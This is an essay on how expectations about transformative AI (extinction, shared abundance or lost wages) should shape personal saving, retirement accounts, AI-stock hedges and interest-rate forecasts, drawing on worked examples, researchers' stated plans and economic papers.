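Under the standard rule in economics, a saver who expects several years without wages keeps saving until one more dollar is worth as much to her today as she expects it to be worth later. Its later value depends on how likely each future is and how badly she would need money in it. An extra dollar would be worth nothing to her if she had died, very little if she were rich, and a great deal if she had no income.

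### A two-period example

Suppose life has two periods, now and later. A woman has an income of 100 now and saves s of it. Her savings double by the later period, which takes about 14 years at 5% interest. She will also have some other income then, Y, from wages, a pension or the government. If her satisfaction in each period rises with the logarithm of her spending, the rule becomes

1/(100 − s) = the expected value of 2/(Y + 2s)

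If Y is 20 and she is sure the world will stay normal, the equation gives s = 45, so she spends 55 now and 110 later. A future in which she is dead adds nothing to the right-hand side, so a 50% chance of extinction halves it, and the best amount for her to save falls to about 27. The table also covers two other possibilities and a second saver whose other income would normally be 100.

| What she expects later | Best saving if Y is normally 20 | Best saving if Y is normally 100 |
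|---|---|---|
| A normal world for certain | 45 | 25 |
| A 50% chance of extinction | 27 | 0 |
| A 50% chance of shared abundance, with other income of 1,000 | 28 | 3 |
| A 50% chance of no other income | 48 | 42 |

The first column fits someone who will soon retire on a small pension. The second fits a young worker who would normally still be earning wages in 14 years, such as the student if she gives up medical school for a job.

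How much a young worker should save depends more on what transformative AI brings than on when it arrives. In each of the last three rows, AI has the same 50% chance of arriving before the later period, yet her best saving ranges from 0 to 42. If she knows only that AI is coming soon, she cannot tell whether to save more or less. When the chance of arrival rises from 25% to 75%, her best saving falls from 14 to 0 if AI causes extinction but rises from 36 to 47 if it ends her wages.

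Most people give some weight to every row. If the young worker thinks there is a 50% chance of a normal world, 25% of extinction and 25% of shared abundance, she should save about 2. If she moves five percentage points from each of the last two to a future with no other income, she should save 20. She would still save 18 if benefits gave her an income of 10 in that future, so the increase doesn't depend much on logarithms making an income of zero infinitely bad. A 10% chance of poverty therefore affects her decision far more than a much larger chance of abundance or extinction.

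These numbers are shares of income over a long period, not targets for each month's pay. They are also based on the assumption that she keeps whatever she saves.

### Musk's case against saving

Elon Musk thinks AI will make saving unnecessary because everyone will be rich. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports that he told a podcast in January not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years". He expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and robots and cheap energy to remove any limit on goods and services. People would receive an income that buys whatever they want. On 29 October he wrote on X that saving for the distant future is "pointless", according to Money Talks News' *Elon Musk Says Saving for the Distant Future Is ‘Pointless.’*

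In the example, the young worker should save nothing if she thinks shared abundance is more than about 56% likely and the only alternative is a normal world with normal wages. The woman close to retirement would have to be 92% sure of shared abundance. But if the alternative is a future without other income, both should keep saving. With a 90% chance of shared abundance and a 10% chance of no other income, both should save about 11.

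Retirement economists concentrate on the possibility that AI will not make saving unnecessary. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) summarises the replies of seven specialists Business Insider interviewed in January. Ekaterina Abramova of London Business School argued that governments would have to redistribute the gains from AI before everyone could prosper. Kristin Pugh, a wealth manager, noted that earlier technologies raised productivity without spreading the gains evenly. Olivia Mitchell, who directs a pension research centre at the Wharton School, accepted that AI could raise productivity and cut costs, but said that security in old age would still depend heavily on people's own savings. The Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026) reports her view that people need to plan for the chance that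 optimistic scenarios fail.

A person can accept any of these replies without doubting what AI will be able to do. The economist Allison Schrager calls herself an AI optimist and owns an index fund, but she rejects Musk's conclusion because she does not think AI can suspend the basic laws of economics (Schrager, in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*).

Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College's retirement research centre questioned Musk's dates and brought up the funding of Social Security, the US state pension. According to Money Talks News, the average retired worker received about $24,900 a year at the end of 2025, and the programme's trustees expect its retirement fund to run out in late 2032. The programme could then pay 78% of benefits, or about $19,400 a year for the average retired worker. Unless Congress acts, a saver's Social Security income could fall even if AI changes nothing.

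The specialists make a good case against saving nothing, but they do not show that people should save as much as before. Someone who sees a substantial chance of shared abundance and has little fear of losing her income has reason to save less.

### Soares and the chance of extinction

Nate Soares has stopped saving for the opposite reason. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended, and he co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google but has not paid into it for about ten years. When an interviewer asked whether humanity had less than an even chance of lasting another ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to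 his 401(k) in a decade*).

At 50%, the woman close to retirement in the example still saves 27, while the young worker saves nothing. Soares is closer to the young worker if he expects to keep earning for as long as humanity survives. His old 401(k) also counts as other income, which weakens the case for adding to it. His choice is therefore consistent with his forecast, but it would be wrong for someone with the same forecast and no savings.

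Other researchers who take extinction seriously give it a much lower probability. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* cites estimates for the next decade of around 10% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and more than 10% from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. A 10% chance of extinction would lower the best saving in the example only from 45 to 42, or from 25 to 21 for the young worker, so a person with Hinton's forecast should save almost as much as if extinction were impossible.

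### How six AI safety specialists save

In November 2026, Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety about their forecasts and their own retirement plans. The table combines the accounts in Mint and in Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Specialist | Forecast | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
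| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has stopped |
| David Krueger, Evitable | More than 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time on it |
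| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, 5% within a few years | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

Yampolskiy told Business Insider that he would prefer not to be poor in the 0.1% of cases where humanity survives. His forecast covers a hundred years. If the risk is the same every year, humanity has about a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years, and a saver in the example with other income of 20 should put aside about 12. A 0.1% chance of reaching the later period would be a weak reason to save, since even someone with no other income would put aside only 0.1 out of 100. His forecast also assumes that humanity does not change course, so his chance of needing the money is higher than 25%.

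People's answers about retirement saving track their forecasts for the next few years more closely than their total estimates of extinction risk. Soares and Krueger, who have given up on saving for retirement, both put the chance of extinction above 50% and think it could come within a decade. Yampolskiy and Mowshowitz give higher probabilities, but over longer periods.

Mowshowitz has another reason to save, which is peace of mind for himself and his family. The two-period example leaves this out because it counts only what savings will buy later. If having savings makes the saver in that example less anxious now, she gets that benefit even if the world ends before she retires.

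Gleave fears that superintelligent AI will leave him unable to earn a living. Suppose the young worker shares his estimate of a 15% chance of catastrophe, treats all of it as extinction, and splits the other 85% equally between a normal world and one where she has only her savings to live on. The best amount for her to save then rises from 25 to 38. Gleave's decision to save more is therefore compatible with fearing extinction. Kirsch's choice is also easy to understand, since people needed money during and after the Covid-19 pandemic.

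These six cases show that people who worry about the same technology can reach opposite decisions without making an obvious mistake. However, we cannot infer how AI researchers in general save from six people chosen by one publication.

### Whether to take the trip to Italy

Some people who expect AGI soon think that anyone in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar now rather than keep it until after 2050. For example, they would advise taking a $7,500 trip to Italy instead of investing the money. They argue that if AI goes well, most goods will become so cheap that time, rather than money, will limit what people can enjoy. If it goes badly, people who saved may not be alive to spend the money. They are arguing against saving for a distant retirement in a world like today's, and they still recommend an emergency fund.

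Critics object that it leaves out returns. If $1,000 today could become $1 million by 2040, and the world of 2040 offers far better things to buy, waiting to spend it could be worth a great deal. The young worker example supports this objection if such returns are likely. If savings grow a thousandfold in the future of shared abundance instead of doubling, her best saving rises from 3 to 42, the same amount as when she has an even chance of losing all other income.

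Some critics go further and imagine investors buying parts of other galaxies. This seems too speculative to justify a small saver giving up a holiday. The world would have to be so unequal that billions of people have no meaningful share of the future, yet orderly enough that the largest owners still respect the claims of someone who once put $7,500 into shares. Even then, few people could save enough before AGI to hold a noticeable share. No ordinary fund has earned anything close to a thousandfold return in 15 years, so the saver should not give that outcome a 50% probability.

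Another reply is that some people get little pleasure from extra spending and want above all the freedom to stop working. For them, a dollar becomes especially valuable as they approach the point where they can live on their investments, and saving gets them there sooner.

The argument for the trip also treats all spending alike. If AI makes travel cheap, Italy will be easier to visit later. In November 2026, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026) asked users of the forum LessWrong whether they had begun working less or doing the things they had always wanted to do. One answered that hurrying to do those things makes sense only if superintelligence will take one of the opportunities away. Another wrote that even someone with an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, because they would then have their whole life ahead of them.

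Spending now is easiest to justify when the experience won't be possible later. A young saver could wait until 2050 to see Florence, unless she wants to go with her grandmother.

### Saving in proportion to the chance of no transformative AI

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a rule that falls between Musk's advice and ordinary retirement planning. Under this rule, a person estimates the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before she retires, and saves that percentage of what she would normally save. If she would normally save $10,000 a year and thinks there is a 40% chance of no transformative AI by then, she saves $4,000.

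The rule assumes that money matters little after transformative AI, because everyone will be either dead or very rich. According to the draft, however, governments might not provide a basic income, and a person who wants to be equally sure of not running out of money should probably save somewhat more than the rule suggests. The two-period example also supports saving more for the woman close to retirement. With an even chance of transformative AI, the rule gives savings of 22.5, compared with 27 if the outcome is extinction and 28 if it is shared abundance.

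Under the rule, the young worker saves 12.5. Her best saving is 3 or less if the only AI futures are extinction and abundance, so the rule has her save too much. If she loses her wages to AI, her best saving is 42, and the rule has her save much too little. The draft makes an exception for people who expect AI to automate their jobs soon. But if transformative AI is defined as AI that replaces most human labour, it would automate most jobs, so the exception covers almost everyone.

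The rule is still a useful check on people who have stopped saving altogether. It is easy to apply and to revise each year as the forecast changes. One commenter recommends a more detailed financial life model by Joel Becker, which takes AGI into account.

The draft also suggests donating much of the money the rule frees up. Someone worried about her own security might instead use it to learn another skill, since, according to the draft, being able to change jobs quickly is even more valuable than savings.

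### A race to own AI labour

So far, the saver's choice has not affected what anyone else receives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy where households compete for AI's income by saving. On the day transformative AI arrives, it replaces every human worker, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, and richer households control more of the AI labour.

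The share each household gets depends on its wealth on that day:

share of AI labour = (own wealth / average wealth)^λ ÷ the average of that quantity across all households

The parameter λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets the same amount, as if the government had given each person a machine that earns their old wage. At λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Higher values favour the rich more strongly. Maresca thinks λ could well be above 1, since the richest owners may gain most of the control over AI.

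Maresca then calculates what interest rates would be once households expect this. The model uses two sets of arrival dates, one based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the other on Metaculus forecasts, which gave more weight to the next few years.

| λ | Extra AI labour for a household 10% richer than average | One-year interest rate, Cotra's dates | One-year interest rate, Metaculus dates |
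|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 21% | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 46% | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Interest rates rise because capital now earns the usual return and also entitles its owner to AI labour if transformative AI arrives. A bond pays only interest, so people will lend only if the interest makes up for the lost claim on AI labour. Suppose capital earns 3%, transformative AI has a 4% chance of arriving next year, all future AI labour is worth twice as much as all capital, and λ is 1. Each extra dollar of capital then brings a claim worth 4% × $2 = 8 cents on average, so a lender would want about 3% + 8% = 11% interest. Maresca's full calculation also accounts for how much households would value the extra income after AI arrives.

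Thirty-year rates also rise, from 7.2% at λ = 0 to 12.2% at λ = 1 with Cotra's dates, and from 5.7% to 12.5% with Metaculus's. Higher rates would benefit a student with savings but make a new loan for medical school more expensive.

With λ = 1, households start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. With λ = 0, they spend more than they produce for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later. As in the two-period example, expecting shared abundance lowers saving and the threat of losing one's income raises it.

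Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and suggests that limits on borrowing, disagreement about timelines and gradual automation would moderate it. No country's households save anything close to that much. The paper is better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

The households in the model start with equal wealth and share the same forecast, so they all save more and none ends up richer than the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The households would be better off if they could agree to save only as much as the expected growth justifies.

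Critics reply that the extra savings could pay for data centres, chips and power plants, which would bring the benefits of AI sooner or multiply the number of AI workers. The model excludes both effects because it fixes the arrival dates in advance and keeps the total supply of labour constant. Maresca acknowledges both simplifications and leaves a version in which people can build more AI labour to future research. The critics' point weakens the claim that the race harms everyone, but an individual would still have a reason to save, because she would want to own some of the new data centres.

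The student differs from Maresca's households in two ways. First, most people do not share her timeline, so she could increase her share relative to theirs by saving before they start. Second, she starts with much less than the average. Suppose she has a tenth of the average wealth and everyone else has exactly the average. Doubling her savings would then raise her AI labour from 10% to 20% of the average share at λ = 1, from 1% to 4% at λ = 2, and from 0.01% to 0.16% at λ = 4. If control over AI goes mainly to the very rich, even extreme saving would give her almost none of it. The better reason for her to save is that she would still own her ordinary savings and whatever they earned.

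### Living on wages that shrink

Wages might also decline over years instead of ending on one day. *How to Die Optimally* (2026) presents a tongue-in-cheek model of this case, worked out largely with the help of Claude and GPT. In the model, AI reduces a person's pay exponentially, and she chooses how much to spend each year until she can no longer afford to live. She survives considerably longer if she plans ahead than if she spends each pay cheque as it arrives. If the return on her savings is above a critical rate, she never runs out of money.

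A simple version shows where such a critical rate comes from. Suppose her pay starts at W and falls at a rate d, she needs at least M a year to live on, and she has no savings yet. The present value of all her future pay is W/(r + d), while living on M forever costs M/r. Her pay is enough if

r ≥ d × M / (W − M)

If she earns $60,000 a year, needs $20,000 a year and sees her pay fall by 10% a year, the critical return is 5%. At a 3% return, her money would last about 39 years if she lived on the minimum from the start. If she spent everything she earned, she could no longer afford the minimum after 11 years. If she already had $205,000 saved, she could live on the minimum indefinitely at a 3% return.

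In the formula, living on less also lowers the critical return, because it leaves more to save and reduces the fund needed. Someone who can live on $15,000 has a critical return of only 3.3%.

Her wages might fall and later recover, as in one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, instead of falling smoothly towards zero. She would then need a much smaller fund. If AI made food and housing cheaper as quickly as it cut her pay, she could also go on living on her wages. Musk expects something like this for all goods, but someone renting in an expensive city has reason to doubt that her rent will fall by 10% a year.

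### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to use them. He thinks they may not have been so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War. But he argues that a small risk of nuclear war should not radically change most people's lives, and notes that religious believers who expected Judgment Day often made poor decisions even given their beliefs.

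Economists have looked for the same behaviour among ordinary households. In a 1986 article, Joel Slemrod found that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater. Inflation, interest rates and taxes also changed over the period he studied, and a single country's history offers too few observations to separate their effects from that of the nuclear threat with much confidence.

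Russett and Slemrod (1993) instead used survey answers from individuals as the Cold War ended, and linked a reduced expectation of nuclear war to higher personal saving. Comparing individuals avoids the problem of national trends, but people who worry about war may differ from others in income, health or general pessimism, any of which could affect how much they save.

Both results are in the direction that the extinction row of the two-period example predicts. They are a poor guide to how much people will save as AI advances, because AI could also leave people alive but without jobs, and few people during the Cold War expected that of nuclear war.

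### Emergency money, employer matching and locked accounts

An emergency fund helps in almost any future that includes a period of unemployment. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses. Someone in an office job exposed to AI may need more. *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) describes studies of mass layoffs in Israel between 1999 and 2009. The layoffs had large and lasting effects on workers' incomes, especially during economic crises and among older and better-paid workers. If the student spends $3,000 a month and saves $1,000, a three-month fund takes nine months to build and a one-year fund takes three years.

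Many American employers match part of what a worker pays into her retirement account. In the example, the young worker should save nothing if she has a 50% chance of surviving to the later period. If her employer adds a dollar for each of hers, her first dollar of saving is worthwhile as long as her chance of surviving is above 25%. A match can therefore justify a contribution that she would otherwise not make given her forecast, provided she stays in the job long enough to keep the employer's share.

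Some people avoid retirement accounts because they may want the money sooner. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace (*How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, 2023) that he was not paying into his 401(k) because he thought the risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted access to his money. Wanting access is a reason to keep savings where they can be withdrawn easily, but not to save less.

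American retirement accounts are less restrictive than they look, as a reply in *No one in my org puts money in their pension* explains. If her employer allows it, a worker who has put taxed income into a Roth 401(k) can move it to a Roth IRA, an individual account, and then withdraw her contributions without further tax. Once the account is five years old, she also has ways to withdraw the gains tax-free before the usual age of 59½. Early withdrawals from other accounts usually incur a 10% penalty as well as income tax. Even so, a worker who put in $1,000 and received a $500 employer match would have $1,350 left after the penalty, before income tax.

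For countries where households already save a lot, Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues propose letting people withdraw part of their long-term savings early, perhaps a third, but only after the government declares a serious and prolonged rise in unemployment. Someone who loses her job in the first wave of automation could wait a long time for that declaration, so she would still need other savings she can use immediately.

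## Investments as a hedge or a bet

People who expect transformative AI often buy shares in the companies that build or supply it, either as a hedge or as a bet. A hedge pays off when the rest of a person's finances do badly, so it can be worth having even at a fair price. A bet is an investment she makes because she thinks the market's forecast is wrong, and it is a good idea only if she knows better than other investors.

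### Wages of 1,000 and savings of 100

Suppose a worker has savings of 100, and her future wages are worth 1,000 if AI develops slowly and 200 if it develops fast. An index fund, which holds shares in hundreds of companies, keeps its value in the slow case and doubles in the fast case. AI shares lose half their value in the slow case and rise to five times their value in the fast case.

| Where she puts her savings | Total if AI is slow | Total if AI is fast |
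|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 | 200 + 200 = 400 |
| AI shares | 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 | 200 + 500 = 700 |

AI shares leave her 50 worse off in the future where she has plenty of money and 300 better off in the future where she is short of it.

If the chance of fast AI is one in seven, or about 14%, AI shares and the index fund earn the same on average. A worker who accepts that forecast should still prefer AI shares. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, she is better off with them whenever the chance of fast AI is above 8%. Between 8% and 14%, she buys them as insurance, even though she expects to earn less than she would in the index fund.

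A retired man with savings of 100 and no wages to lose would need to put the chance of transformative AI above 43% to buy AI shares. If the market's forecast is 14%, he would be betting against it. A worker who puts the chance at 60% has two reasons to buy: to hedge against losing her wages and to bet against the market's forecast. She can separate the hedge from the bet by asking how many AI shares she would hold if she thought the market was right.

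The hedge helps much less when the worker has little money. If she has savings of 10, she ends up with 250 in the fast future by holding AI shares and 220 by holding the index fund. That is a gain of only 14%, compared with 75% in the earlier example. In the other future, she ends up with 1,005 in AI shares or 1,010 in the index fund. She would need about 178 in AI shares to be equally well off in both futures. The 22-year-old who gives up medical school has almost nothing to invest, so for several years the amount she saves will matter more than what she buys.

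### When pay already depends on AI

An engineer at an AI company may need the opposite hedge. Suppose her future pay is worth 600 if AI is slow and 1,500 if it is fast, and she has 100 in her employer's shares, which behave like the AI shares above. Her pay and shares together are then worth 650 if AI is slow and 2,000 if it is fast. If she moves the 100 into the index fund, the totals are 700 and 1,700. She should sell the shares unless she thinks the chance of fast AI is above 31%, more than twice the market's forecast.

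Gioino (2026), in *AI’s entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers’ retirement plans*, describes employees whose salary, bonus, career and shares could all suffer at once. Jonny Jonson, a wealth adviser she interviewed, distinguishes the risk people feel comfortable with from their "risk ability", the loss they could absorb. Some of the employees he describes have made 20 times their money on paper. Others joined later and worry that one company will win the whole market. For this second group, shares in their employer are a poor hedge even against fast AI, because a rival might be the company that profits.

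Government bonds can cushion a slump in AI shares. According to the German article *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 5.14% in early November 2026 to 4.9% at the end of the month, apparently because investors wanted safety while shares were under pressure. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond by only roughly 2%.

The engineer's position changes if fast AI progress would replace her too. If a company built the automated researcher that OpenAI is aiming for, it might pay its owners more and its junior staff less. Her pay would then fall as her shares rose, as in the first worker's case. She has to judge whether her job is more threatened by a slump in the industry or by its success.

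### How the hedge could fail

The example assumes that fast AI enriches shareholders of listed AI companies, but the gains could go to people who own something else. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that can buy shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. In the model, a sudden advance in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by 25%. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, and their dividends more than triple. AI shares therefore protect households only partly, because households can't buy enough of the AI businesses that displace them.

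Many investors want this protection, which makes it expensive. With a 1% yearly chance of such an advance, AI shares in Chen's model cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface points out errors, including a faulty proposition about blocking AI development. The paper is more useful for explaining why a hedge might be expensive than for estimating its price.

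In the first example, doubling the price of AI shares would nearly ruin the hedge. Savings of 100 would buy half as many shares, and the worker would end up with 1,025 or 450. She would prefer AI shares to the index fund only if the chance of fast AI were above 37%. Nobody can tell from a share price how much of it comes from hedgers, expected profits or enthusiasm.

Competition could also pass the gains to customers. If several companies sell similar AI, they have to cut their prices, and customers such as hospitals and law firms keep most of the savings. If AI companies needed land or power plants, the owners could charge them more. Governments could tax the profits, and a small shareholder might lose her property altogether. The next table adds a future in which AI advances quickly but AI shares lose half their value, while the index fund still doubles because other companies benefit.

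| Savings of 100 in | Slow AI | Fast AI, AI shares gain | Fast AI, other companies gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 1,100 | 400 | 400 |
| AI shares | 1,050 | 700 | 250 |
| Half in each | 1,075 | 550 | 325 |

Someone who holds only AI shares is now poorest in a future where she has also lost most of her wages. Splitting her money between AI shares and other investments would improve that outcome, but she would gain less in the best one.

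A crash on the way to fast AI could do similar damage. Suppose her AI shares fall in value from 100 to 50 in the same year that she loses her job, and she sells 20 worth to pay the rent. If the shares later reach five times their original price, her remaining 30 will be worth 300, instead of the 500 she would have had without selling. An emergency fund in cash would let her pay the rent and keep the shares. In a catastrophe that kills everyone, no investment pays, so AI shares have a smaller premium in Chen's model when extinction is more likely.

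### What fast growth or extinction should do to interest rates

In early 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post, which became the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. As in the two-period example, people save less if they expect to be rich or dead soon. Lenders then become scarce, so borrowers must pay more. The standard formula is

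r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the risk of death, g is economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 points to ρ, just as a hazard adds to the interest rate in the break-even formula for training.

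At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. They thought market prices were strongly inconsistent with transformative AI arriving within ten years.

That reasoning works best against confident forecasts. Extra money would be worth very little to people whom rapid growth had already made rich, so bond prices mostly reflect the futures in which growth stays normal. The table applies the formula to an immediate but uncertain jump to 30% growth.

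| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 31% | 31% |

Investors could assign a 10% probability to explosive growth with little effect on the 30-year interest rate. A 50% probability would clearly raise the ten-year rate, which would still reach 7.7% if growth jumped only after five years.

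Higher rates hurt people who own long-term bonds, because a bond's payments stay the same while new bonds pay more. If rates rise from 3% to 10%, a bond that makes a single payment in ten years loses 48% of its value, while one that pays in one year loses 6%. An ordinary rise can also cause large losses. A 30-year government bond sold in August 2020 at a yield of 1.4% traded in July 2026 at about 48 cents on the dollar (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*).

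People who owe money at a fixed rate gain when interest rates rise. A homeowner paying 6% on her mortgage would do well if savings accounts paid 15%, provided she had savings to put in them. But she would still owe her payments if she lost her job to AI, and her home might lose value if her neighbours had lost their jobs too. A fixed-rate mortgage is a bet on interest rates that can make losing her wages more damaging. It suits someone who wants the house anyway and has enough savings to cover a few years of payments.

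Chow and colleagues also suggested that philanthropists who thought markets were wrong could borrow cheaply to fund work on AI safety. Borrowing is much more expensive now, and households pay higher interest rates than the government does. Someone who borrows to spend because she expects the world to end must still repay the loan if it doesn't.

### How bond markets have reacted to AI

If this theory is right and investors take AI seriously, yields should rise when a new model turns out to be impressive. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found the opposite. The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more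 than a tenth of a percentage point.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around releases that moved the date earlier, and the pattern held when they removed any one, two or three events. In the standard theory, the average release would have lowered either expected growth in spending by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. It is odd that signs of faster AI progress would lower either one.

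The effect also seems suspiciously large. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) notes that the estimates imply model releases in 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, and calls this a puzzle. Björkegren also found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

One explanation is that if the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets, everyone else may want safe bonds more than before. Maresca, whose earlier model of a savings race predicted higher interest rates, has since built one in which AI can lower them in this way. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11%, the safe rate falls almost to zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from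 6 percentage points to more than 20. In that case, shares would be a good hedge and a bet on rising rates would lose money.

Government finances could also explain falling yields without anyone expecting transformative AI, since faster growth brings in more tax and makes public debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and, if markets took full account of it, lower yields by about 0.7 points. An extra half point of annual growth would keep the debt near 124% of national income in 2055 instead of 172%.

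Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory's starting point because "economic growth" can take different forms. A person who expects to have more of today's goods has less reason to save, but one who expects new medicines that could add decades to her life might save more.

Real yields have nevertheless risen a great deal. In November 2025, the US government sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 1.843% (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). At the auction on 19 November 2026, the yield was 2.903%, the highest since July 2002 (*Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen*, 2026). Four days later, market yields were 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty (*US-Anleihen*, 2026). The thirty-year yield is twice what it was when Chow and colleagues wrote, but in their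 formula it corresponds to growth of only about 2.2% a year.

Nobody has shown that AI caused the rise. Dolan, in *Bond yields may finally be baking in an AI world*, argues that it caused much of it, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) also says that data centres push rates up, but finds that lower housing investment has so far offset this. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because a sharp fall in AI shares in the first week of November hardly moved long-term yields. One week is weak evidence, though Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, also found little sign of an AI effect. Their four estimates of the long-run real rate have risen since 2020 but fell by a total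 of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI news. News about government budgets accounted for only about a fifth of the rise.

A saver can't infer from these yields when AGI will arrive, and she can't be sure whether fast AI progress would raise or lower them. She can avoid a large loss by keeping the money she wants safe in short-term bonds, or in inflation-linked bonds that mature when she expects to need it. If she bought the thirty-year bond and held it to maturity, she would earn 3.19% a year above inflation regardless of changes in its price, as long as the government paid.

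### A model portfolio from 2023

*How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* is a November 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong in which Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, asked three people with experience in finance how to invest for AGI. Will Eden, a biotech investor, preferred index funds because they automatically hold more of whichever companies win. Zvi Mowshowitz was happier to buy individual shares. Noah Kreutter, a trader, named six companies: the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC, their supplier ASML, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He also recommended betting against long-term bonds, taking a cheap mortgage somewhere like Wisconsin, and skipping graduate school.

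Habryka ended up with a plan that his guests thought reasonable. He would put about half his money in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, and 3–5% in each of the six companies. He would put another 2–5% in call options, which give the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today.

By late 2024, Kreutter's six shares had returned about 60% a year, weighted by company size, far more than the S&P 500. Chip companies did best. One fund with an AI label, whose largest holdings had puzzled participants in the discussion, gained only 12% in 2024, while an ordinary technology fund gained 34%. Betting against long-term bonds had also disappointed, although the rise in yields over the past year would have helped anyone who kept the bet going.

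This record shows that the participants chose good investments during one year of an AI boom. It doesn't show that the shares hedged anyone's wages, because wages didn't collapse. People who buy the same shares now also pay prices that reflect the companies' success. The bond bet is a warning about timing. As one participant said, an investor who bets too early can lose her money and have nothing left to invest when her prediction comes true.

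Options make that problem worse, because they expire. They appeal to someone with small savings, since a little money can bring a large gain and she can't lose more than she paid. But one commenter cited evidence that long-dated options on very large price rises lose money on average, because gamblers bid up their prices. Habryka learned about expiry dates while trading with pretend money. One successful position grew to more than 60% of his portfolio, then expired worthless after he had stopped checking for two months. Borrowing to buy shares is more dangerous still, because a sudden crash could leave her in debt even if prices recovered the next day.

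### Gleave's split and the AI already in an index fund

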